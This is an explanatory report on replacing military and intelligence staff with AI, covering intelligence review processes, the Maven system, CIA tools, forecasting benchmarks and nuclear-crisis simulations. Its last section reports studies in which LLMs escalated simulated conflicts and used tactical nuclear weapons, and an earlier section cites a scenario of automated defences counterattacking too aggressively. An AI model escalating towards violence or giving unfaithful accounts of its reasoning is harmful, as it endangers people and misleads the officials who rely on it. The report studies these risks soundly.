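# Replacing military and intelligence staff with AI: entrenched policy, lost checks and the autonomous military-industrial complex

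## What does it mean to automate a military or an intelligence service, and what is the worry?

Armed forces and intelligence services are large bureaucracies, and many of their staff never fire a weapon or run a spy. They translate, summarise, check, estimate costs, draft documents, raise objections and sign off on decisions. Automating such an institution means handing this work to artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can summarise, draft, answer questions and, with the right tools, act. An AI agent uses such tools to carry out a task over many steps. The transfer has begun, and the CIA has produced its first intelligence report written by AI. The worry is that automation could remove the people who now notice when something is wrong, argue about it or refuse to go along.

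### How a report reaches a decision-maker

The U.S. intelligence community, for example, consists of eighteen organisations. Its published overview, *How the IC Works*, divides their work into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation.

Suppose the White House wants to know whether a hostile state is about to test a long-range missile. Policymakers make the question a priority and work out with officials called issue coordinators what information they need. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, records a call between two engineers. A satellite photographs the launch site. The recording and the photograph are raw intelligence, because nobody has examined them properly yet. Technicians decode the call, linguists translate it, and imagery specialists process the photograph. An analyst then compares this material with everything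 else the agencies know about the missile programme and writes an assessment of what is happening and what it means for the United States. Once colleagues have reviewed it, the assessment is finished intelligence. If the analyst finds a gap, a new request goes to the collectors.

Other people can disagree with a draft during review, when managers edit it and analysts at other agencies comment on it. *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief*, a former writer's account in The Cipher Brief, describes this process for the morning intelligence digest that goes to the president and a few senior officials. It advises writers to bring evidence to every dispute and to leave room in the text to explain any that remain unresolved. On the morning of delivery, the writer briefs the briefers, who take the item to the president and the other readers.

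More important questions get a National Intelligence Estimate, which the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* ranks as the most formal level of strategic analysis. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a senior official, a military leader or the chair of a congressional committee can request one. An intelligence officer then writes terms of reference, which set out the key questions. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* adds that these terms go to all the agencies for comment before anyone drafts the estimate. Sherman Kent, who long ran the CIA's office for such estimates, described the remaining stages in a once-secret account (Kent, 1975). The agencies send contributions, the draft is coordinated with their representatives, a board gives final clearance, anyone still unpersuaded can formally dissent, and a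 post-mortem identifies what the intelligence lacked.

The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* calls the procedure "a system of checks and balances". A declassified CIA paper lists keeping policymakers out of analysis and coordination as one of the safeguards, and says the integrity of the people involved matters at least as much as the process.

In practice the steps overlap, and an impatient policymaker may see material before an analyst has weighed it. The WMD Commission investigated the false American judgements about Iraq's weapons. *Analysis*, a chapter of its 2005 report, says that keeping the agencies' analytic units separate serves a "vital function", because separate units produce competing views. But the commission also found analysts who did not know that colleagues elsewhere were doing similar work, and who struggled to state their assumptions or to tell policymakers plainly what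 they did not know.

### How a staff task moves through a defence ministry

A ministry's everyday business follows a similar path, though details vary by country. If an ally asks for air-defence radars, the minister's office sends the request, with a deadline, to a directorate. There it goes to an action officer, a staff member who drafts papers, coordinates offices and carries a task through the bureaucracy. The action officer looks up what law and policy allow, asks the logistics staff how many radars are in store, asks commanders how many they can spare, and writes a short paper with a recommendation.

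The draft then goes to every office with a stake in the answer. Lawyers check it against export law. The budget office checks the cost, the regional desk considers how the ally's neighbours will react, and the intelligence staff ask whether the technology might leak. Each office agrees, asks for changes or objects. The action officer resolves the issues that can be settled at that level and sends the paper up through a division head and a director to the official with authority to sign. Once it is signed, other staff carry out the decision through orders, shipments and contracts.

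*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out that people thinking about militaries easily overlook the seemingly mundane support work that the fighting arm needs to function. Officers have to work out what they may and must do from volumes of code and regulation, and vendors already market AI tools for that search and for routine planning.

### Assistance, delegation and replacement

Automation comes in three degrees. One is assistance, where AI helps a person do a task. For example, before an American agency can share a classified document with an ally, somebody has to remove whatever would reveal sources and methods. The political scientist Henry Farrell writes in *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war*, a post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, that LLMs can take over part of this job, to great advantage.

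In delegation, AI does the task and a person approves the result. Farrell's darker example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. He quotes a +972 Magazine investigation in which a source inside the military described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the investigation, the army knew that Lavender made errors in roughly 10 percent of cases. The account rests on disaffected insiders, but it shows how cursory a person's formal approval can become.

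Replacement means that AI does the task and the post disappears. For example, a translation section might close because software now handles every intercept. Some people have expected replacement on a much larger scale. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University recounts a conversation shortly after Donald Trump won his second term. One of the essay's authors asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the federal government, whether dismissing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it made no difference, because AI with human-level general ability would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of those posts anyway.

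People closer to military practice describe more modest changes. The sociologist Anthony King interviewed 123 insiders in the United States, Britain and Israel for his book *AI, Automation, and War*. According to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, he argues that armed forces are acquiring AI tools to support decisions about planning, targeting and cyber operations, and that AI is not replacing humans. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, as saying that AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

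Such assurances guarantee less than they seem to, because delegation at the top can coexist with replacement below. If AI agents took over the legal, budget and regional checks on the radar paper, the people who used to read it before it reached a human official would be gone. That official would still sign it, so the ministry could truthfully claim that a person had decided.

### Automated institutions and autonomous weapons

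Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target with no further human action, are only one part of military AI, though much of the public argument concerns them. An army with no such weapons could still use software to list its enemies, write its war plan and order its ammunition. A navy could also use guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles while people do every other job.

Farrell worries less about robot armies than about half-autonomous systems inside bureaucracies. The Pentagon has so much bureaucracy because modern war depends on getting things to roughly the right place at the right time, which takes a great many decisions that have to fit together. LLMs are valuable to the Pentagon because they help with this coordination by gathering and translating information across a huge organisation. Farrell fears that half-autonomous systems would let officials do things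 they could not do before, with a great deal of error. His examples are selecting targets abroad and, at home, assembling commercially available data into profiles of citizens.

The theory behind this comes from the Knight essay, which builds on Farrell's joint work with other scholars. Drawing on Herbert Simon and Charles Lindblom, two classic students of administration, the essay argues that much coordination in a bureaucracy runs sideways and upwards, as offices with competing goals adjust to one another. The budget office and the regional desk want different things from the radar decision, and no formula can put a monetary value on a neighbour's alarm, so somebody has to make a judgement. Often the offices revise the goal itself while they argue about the means. The essay therefore rejects the picture that enthusiasts for automated government tend to have, in which a bureaucracy is a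 chain of command, every layer distorts the leader's order a little, and obedient software would be pure gain.

On this view, bureaucracies and LLMs both compress a complicated world into summaries that people can act on, and every summary leaves something out. According to the essay, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering wants employees to have AI agents check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. Such a tool could help thousands of officials work towards the same goals, but it could also hide from them whatever the strategy leaves out. The essay does not conclude that leaders will simply gain control. Chinese provincial officials have long doctored the statistics their superiors use to judge them, and officials assessed by an LLM could learn to doctor the documents it reads.

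### Eisenhower's two warnings

The vocabulary for the larger fear comes from President Dwight Eisenhower's farewell address of 17 January 1961 (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*). Until the Second World War, he said, the United States had no armaments industry, and civilian manufacturers could make weapons when required. Now it had a permanent one, with three and a half million people directly engaged in the defence establishment and annual military spending larger than the net income of all American corporations. Eisenhower, a former general, thought the country needed this, but he warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex", a term that now covers the linked interests of armed forces, arms makers and the politicians who fund them. The word "unsought" matters because a standing arms industry,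 its military customers and the towns that depend on both can push policy towards more weapons without anyone conspiring.

Eisenhower also warned that research had become so expensive that government contracts were replacing curiosity, and he feared that federal money would come to dominate the nation's scholars. He saw the opposite danger too, that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". In *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address*, a report filed for the news agency UPI that night, Eaton (1961) combined this elite with the military-industrial complex into a single "military-scientific industrial elite". Eisenhower had treated them separately, and they can distort policy for different reasons. An industry wants sales, while experts have influence because officials depend on knowledge they cannot check themselves.

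One supplier of military AI could sell a ministry both the software that assesses threats and the weapons used to respond to them. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports a Pentagon budget of $1 trillion for fiscal year 2026, up more than 13 percent in a year. It also reports exponential growth in contracts for companies that specialise in AI, led by the data firm Palantir and Anduril, which makes autonomous systems. Eisenhower's remedy was "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry", which requires people who are able to know what the military machinery is doing.

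### Three separate claims

What people fear from all this comes down to three claims, which can be true or false independently of one another.

One worry is that flawed policy becomes harder to correct. Policy entrenchment means that a policy persists despite available evidence against it, because the institution does not raise, pass on or act on that evidence. If AI replaces the linguist who doubts a translation and the lawyer who objects to a draft, there may be nobody to pass such evidence upwards. This could happen even if nobody acts in bad faith. But the worry depends on human staff being good at correcting policy, and the WMD Commission gave reason to doubt that they are. It reported that outside reviews had criticised American intelligence since 1949 and that many of the same problems remained largely unresolved.

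Another worry is that power becomes easier to abuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that soldiers, police and intelligence officers tie a government to its population in two ways. A ruler who does too much harm to them or the people they come from risks overthrow, and they can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both ties. The danger here is an AI workforce that obeys too well. Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described the appeal of such a workforce in a passage quoted in the Knight essay. An executive's command gets distorted as it passes down through layers of managers, he wrote, whereas millions of AI agents would carry it out in unison. He observed that the technology was arriving just as Trump's party sought to advance theories of nearly undivided presidential authority.

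The remaining claim is that the whole military-industrial complex could become autonomous, with AI performing threat assessment, requirements, design, production and use of weapons as one loop. The phrase "autonomous military-industrial complex" is a description with no recognised author, and nobody has built such a system. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario about the last step, the use of weapons. Drones replace soldiers, then AI systems take over almost all control of the drones, and national leaders who want to look tough in negotiations program their "red lines" directly into the machines. The automated defences start with a small remit but counterattack too aggressively, and the conflict escalates rapidly. People still choose the red lines in this scenario, whereas in the full loop software would also decide which threats called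 for new weapons, and would design and order them.

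## How much of the work has already passed to AI?

In late 2026, AI mostly assists people in the American armed forces and intelligence agencies. Delegation to AI is spreading, especially in imagery and targeting, but clear cases of replacement are hard to find. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study informed by his service as an Army aviation officer, Steckler (2026) describes the military's current systems as mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. A tool's degree of automation depends on what a person still does before the result takes effect, not on official labels such as "co-worker".

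### The intelligence agencies

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says AI generated the report, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved. Neither outlet gives the subject or readers of the report, which may not have been finished intelligence. The CIA delegated the work if an analyst read and approved the report, but went past delegation for that one document if nobody did. Neither outlet mentions any post being eliminated.

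Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. They included data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The number is a poor measure of how much work has passed to AI, since a project can be a trial in one office or a tool for the whole agency.

Over the next two years, Ellis plans to build "AI co-workers" into every platform that CIA analysts use. He said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help them draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Key judgements, however, are the main conclusions of an assessment, and choosing them is a large part of an analyst's thinking. Comparing a draft with the standards is part of a reviewing manager's job. An analyst who adjusts a machine's key judgements is already close to approving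 the machine's work, so assistance could become delegation without anyone deciding that it should. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, which would make the delegation deliberate.

A June 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes OSIRIS, a CIA tool that uses LLMs to combine large volumes of news, social media and other public material, write summaries and answer analysts' questions through a chatbot. The tool assists analysts rather than replacing them as long as policymakers still get their assessments from an analyst. But the piece reports that policymakers are beginning to use such platforms themselves. It gives the hypothetical example of an ambassador who questions an AI system in the half hour before a meeting and comes away with a validated assessment. Analysts could lose their role in that exchange even if their posts remain.

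Tools like this also collect analysts' questions in one place. In November 2026 news broke that attackers had breached an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to analyse open sources. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* doesn't identify the system as OSIRIS, but it quotes security experts who warned that an adversary could learn from analysts' searches what American intelligence was watching and where its blind spots were.

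The National Security Agency (NSA) has used machine translation for much longer. An internal document in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* describes translation software for more than 70 languages, which helped staff decide whether a text deserved careful human translation. The Cipher Brief reports that the software now covers more than 90 languages and identifies speakers automatically, and that analysts use it to sort millions of intercepts and focus on the relevant ones. The software assists linguists with the calls that reach them, but it also in effect decides which calls do not, because nobody will listen to those it ranks as irrelevant. Most of those calls would have gone unheard without the software too, since no agency could hire enough linguists.

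AI has taken over more of the work in imagery analysis than in any other area. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses pictures from satellites and aircraft, circulates some products that no person has handled. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, says these carry a standard notice that the product "has not been touched by human hands". He thought it important that commanders, the defence secretary and the president know this. According to The Cipher Brief, some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

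This goes beyond delegation as defined earlier, because nobody approves the individual product. The notice is honest, but the reader who must judge whether the product is right has less time and less skill with imagery than an NGA analyst. How much that matters depends on the task. Software may count vehicles at a base as well as a person can, but explaining why they are there takes analysis. *AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence itself as delegation, in which policymakers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them because they can't watch a missile site themselves. When the service has software examine the images instead, the official receives a conclusion that nobody in the agency has checked against the picture.

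Review and coordination still run largely at human speed. The Cipher Brief describes analysts who get machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, source checks and approval. The piece treats this delay as a process to redesign, but the delay also gives colleagues time to object. An agency that shortened it carelessly would lose those objections.

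Leaders still want to move faster. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the agencies to speed up AI procurement, and that the NSA planned to start setting up an AI centre in October and have it at full capacity in January 2027. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it realises it.

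### The Maven Smart System

The main example in defence is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

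Data comes from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 sources. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. When a user selects a target, the software can propose and rank aircraft or other weapons to hit it, based on constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same system. Staff can also question LLMs in ordinary language and use them to look for patterns across thousands of detections and to help develop courses of action.

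In Maven, a person approves the label and later the strike. This is delegation with a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a machine's proposal before it takes effect. Between the two approvals, though, the software influences which options the person sees and in what order.

Steckler cites an NGA official who said that computer vision raised the rate from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's LLM, raised it to 5,000. Neither Steckler nor CSIS says how many people check those targets or how long they spend on each, so the public can't tell from these figures how careful the approval is.

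The CSIS explainer includes one comparison that comes close to replacement. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But an exercise is easier than a war, two decades of other improvements separate the two cells, and CSIS gives no error rates for either. It also doesn't claim that the Army dismissed anyone. If an army plans its next war around cells of 20, however, it may never create the other posts, and that replacement wouldn't show up as redundancies.

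Maven is spreading quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. A senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had increased demand. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that by March Maven was in use at every combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function. That month the Pentagon also decided to make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding.

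The whole Marine Corps now also has access to Maven under an agreement of 1 October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). A Maven application has replaced the Marines' manual process for filing situation reports, the regular accounts that units send to headquarters. Terrill doesn't say how much of the writing the software does, so the application could be anything from an online form to a tool that writes the reports itself. According to an official figure he cites, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon never had that many readers for the job, so much of this is work that nobody did before.

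### Ordinary staff work

Maven began with imagery and targets, but the Pentagon now uses it for office work too. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven is moving into logistics, readiness and budgets, and has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Staff can also use general-purpose assistants from Google, OpenAI and xAI through the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service. An action officer who uses one to summarise a regulation or tidy a paper is getting assistance.

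Other uses are closer to the checks that a paper must pass before a decision. Croxton describes trials of AI for contracts and legal advice in which people stay involved and approvals still slow the work. CSIS describes a Maven feature for sharing intelligence with allies that tracks disclosure rules, processes requests and automatically sends out products that can be released. In the radar example, the equivalent would be software that drafts the lawyer's opinion and sends it on once someone clears it. The lawyer would keep the post but spend the day approving the software's drafts rather than forming opinions.

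At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the department was already good at tactical uses and that his job now was to link supply chains and logistics back to procurement. He was describing shared data and workflows, which fall far short of letting AI decide what to buy.

### Did AI cause the staff cuts?

American defence and intelligence agencies lost many people in 2025 while they were adopting AI. Steckler reports that the Defense Department lost roughly 8 percent of its civilian workforce that year, along with institutional knowledge. In May 2025 the Pentagon also ordered its testing office, which checks whether new weapons work, to cut its staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. The CIA had a wave of retirements. None of these accounts attributes the losses to AI.

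The person close to DOGE who expected AI to make most government experts unnecessary is evidence that at least some people had the idea in mind, but not that AI is already doing the work. Steckler describes the remaining Pentagon staff taking on more responsibility and doesn't mention machines absorbing the work. Understaffed offices could also be adopting AI because they have lost people, rather than losing people because of AI. The testing office shows that an institution can lose a check on its mistakes without any machine taking over, so looking only at automation would miss such losses.

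The CIA is recruiting again. Aaj Tak's *CIA कर रही है 20 साल की सबसे बड़ी भर्ती*, a Hindi report, quotes Ellis as telling a cybersecurity conference that the agency was bringing in its largest class of operations officers in 20 years and was on course to meet all its hiring targets for the 2026 fiscal year. He wants the workforce to be more technical in five years' time. This hiring counts against the idea that the CIA is simply replacing people with software. But operations officers recruit human sources, a job that AI is badly placed to do, so hiring them is weak evidence about the future of analysts.

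### Other countries

NATO bought Maven in 2025 for its military headquarters in Europe and announced in June 2026 that the system was fully ready for use. According to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report based on Reuters, Germany and France haven't adopted it for their own forces. In April, the head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out buying it because he found it unthinkable that a private company's employees might have access to the national military database. Palantir's head for Britain and Europe replied to such worries that customers have full operational control, and that neither the company nor the American government can switch the system off remotely. Germany's reluctance therefore concerns who controls the software, and might disappear if a trusted German firm offered something similar.

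Semafor reports that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was already using AI in 2024, but gives no details of the work. Israel has delegated targeting work to its Lavender system. Steckler writes that China's military is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. That is little evidence of what work Chinese staffs have themselves handed to AI.

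Ukraine is a useful test of claims about how quickly war leads armies to replace people with AI. Its commander-in-chief said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes. Steckler finds that Ukrainian drones use AI to recognise targets and to keep flying towards them after losing contact with the pilot. But every system still needs at least one human operator, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

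### What holds adoption back

In his study, Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as the test case. He then asks what would happen to each if the United States entered a total war with a country of equal strength, such as China.

| Barrier | What it means | Likely effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | AI is not yet reliable enough in unpredictable conditions | More money and talent, though the hardest problems may remain |
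| Cultural inertia | People prefer familiar methods | Strong at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Slow rules for buying and approving | Much weaker |
| Political obstacles | Resistance from Congress, voters, companies or campaigners | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Too few factories, workers and parts | Output rises, but labour costs and shortages of key parts persist |
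| Testing and evaluation | Systems need to show that they are safe and effective | Faster, with some minimum standard |
| Integration | Units need training, doctrine and logistics to use new systems | Still difficult |
| Oversight | People have to approve missions and the use of force | Some approvals speed up, but commanders probably keep their authority |

The forecasts about war rest on Steckler's judgement and on comparisons with Ukraine and the Second World War. The evidence for the peacetime barriers is more direct. In 2023, for example, the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years through a programme called Replicator, but it had delivered hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Two officials involved blamed bureaucratic hurdles, including a rule-bound choice of contracts and a selection committee whose officers may have lacked the technical knowledge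 to choose well.

A military whose culture makes it slow to adopt good AI tools could be just as slow to abandon bad ones. For about a decade the Army tried to pair its Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow. The drones couldn't keep up, and units began leaving them at home when they deployed. The Army kept the programme until 2025 anyway, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persevering with the scheme. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success, and a lack of channels for junior leaders to say that the idea was failing.

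Some constraints apply to both desk software and drones. An Army manager responsible for supplying AI complained in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled. At the conference Harper covered, a senior official explained that the Pentagon also lacks secure computing power because it can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon requested $4.2 billion for government AI infrastructure, but Congress had not approved the money when Steckler wrote. A lack of trust also limits the use of AI. During the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement, one American warship captain postponed an AI software update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat.

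Other constraints hardly apply to office work. An AI system that drafts legal advice needs no airframe, battery or rare earth minerals, and Steckler expects testing to be cheaper and oversight lighter for software that doesn't kill anyone. Most of the shortages he expects to outlast the start of a war therefore protect drone pilots' jobs more than staff officers' jobs. This suggests that desk work could be automated faster than fighting during a major war, when a mistaken assessment would do the most harm and colleagues would have the least time to dispute it.

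Steckler would keep some of the barriers, modernising testing and oversight instead of removing them. He also recommends anonymous channels for service members to report failing systems. He points to the B-29 bomber, which the United States rushed into production in the Second World War before testing was complete. Engine problems destroyed more B-29s than enemy fire did.

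## Can AI do the work of analysts and staff officers?

AI systems can now do much of the reading, translating and summarising that analysts do, and they forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. The evidence that they can judge a hostile leader's intentions or advise a president in a crisis is much weaker, and some findings are alarming. The difference matters because one job often includes all of these tasks. The analyst in the missile example has to understand the engineers' call, estimate the probability of a launch and work out what the other government hopes to gain from it.

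### Reading, translating and summarising

The political scientist Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) lists translation and image recognition among the tasks where machine learning succeeded after older, rule-based software had done poorly. Today's agents can also find the documents they translate. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes an agent built by the forecasting start-up Preseen that interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The author, who works with Preseen, estimates that an LLM can do a week of human research in half an hour, but adds that agents still fail on some web pages that people read easily.

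Even Joel Brenner, a sceptic and former head of American counterintelligence policy, says AI writes excellent summaries and is very good at supply-chain analysis and contract management (Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*).

Some mistakes in this work are easier to catch than others. A linguist who doubts a translation can listen to the recording again, but nobody is likely to notice when triage software wrongly discards an important call. Readers who see only a summary are almost as unlikely to notice that it omits a source's doubts. An agency could measure both problems by having people check a random sample of the discarded and summarised material, but it would have to keep some of its linguists to do so.

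The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners building an AI-based intelligence team, proposes that software sort and flag material, and that an analyst accept its suggestions, challenge them or supply missing context. The team leaves judgement to people because a model's explanation of its conclusion, however fluent, may not give the real reason for it. A reviewer can check the evidence a model cites, but can't rely on the model to explain why it gave one report more weight than another.

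### Forecasting

Forecasting is the analytic skill that outsiders can measure best. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

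The human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record on such questions. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares superforecasters with AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that superforecasters scored 0.074, 0.111 and 0.115 on three of its question sets, while the best LLM systems on its leaderboard scored 0.107, 0.133 and 0.145 (lower is better). The paper claimed its own system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though it also called ForecastBench relatively easy.

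Many claims of this kind rest on backtesting, in which researchers ask a model about events whose outcome is already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts them because information about the outcome can leak into the model's research. Live tournaments avoid the problem, since nobody knows the answers yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs one in which a team of the best AI forecasting bots competes against professional forecasters, or Pros. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series so far:

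| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros were clearly better in mid-2025, but a year later their lead had almost vanished. They may still have had a modest advantage in the later result, because scores vary so much from question to question that it could go undetected. Four of the ten Pros also beat every individual bot. The bots did well partly because Metaculus picked the ten best. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a ministry that bought a forecasting system without testing it could get a much worse one.

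Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. That projection covered ordinary models answering a standard prompt, whereas the leading systems add more steps. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it for relevance, collects forecasts from several models and has another LLM weigh their reasoning. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches, which are less stringent than a head-to-head test.

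In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep advancing while the human benchmark stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also accepts that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus series doesn't have this weakness, and it shows a similar result.

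A more awkward objection is that, on market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast made by other people. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August and found that 442 did worse than the price they were given. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than knowing when to submit the market price unchanged.

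### How intelligence questions differ

An analyst who is asked whether a foreign general is planning a coup has no market price to start from. Many intelligence questions also lack a deadline and a rule for settling who was right, which tournament questions have. Historians may still disagree decades later about whether a ruler mobilised troops to invade or to win concessions, and without an agreed answer nobody can calculate a Brier score for the forecast.

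Forecasting bots also work from different evidence than intelligence services do. The bots mostly read public material, and few people try to fool them in particular. An intelligence service works from fragments that another state has tried to hide or fake. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far lean towards short time horizons, while governments also want to know what a rival's navy will look like in fifteen years.

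Policymakers usually need to know what will happen if they do something. In the radar example, the regional desk wants to know whether the neighbour will mobilise if the ally gets its radars. This is a conditional forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there think the systems have improved but still trail the best superforecasters.

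Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If ministers tend to send radars when war already looks likely, radar shipments will often precede mobilisation without causing it. The institute is studying the problem with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. Meanwhile, Mantic, another forecasting start-up, has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

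Intelligence agencies could run their own test by giving analysts and AI systems the same classified reports and scoring both on questions whose answers will later become known. The team writing in The Cipher Brief wants analysts to record each judgement as they make it and not revise it later, so that it can be scored against events. They admit they do not yet have a long track record.

### Judging intentions and giving advice in a crisis

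Researchers use simulations to study how AI would handle a nuclear crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early ones. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several LLMs tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, changed their answers with the wording of the scenario and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

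Payne, of King's College London, wanted to study longer contests in which reputation matters. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, up to 1,000, for his analysis, but the models saw only the descriptions. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

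| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Games won with no deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

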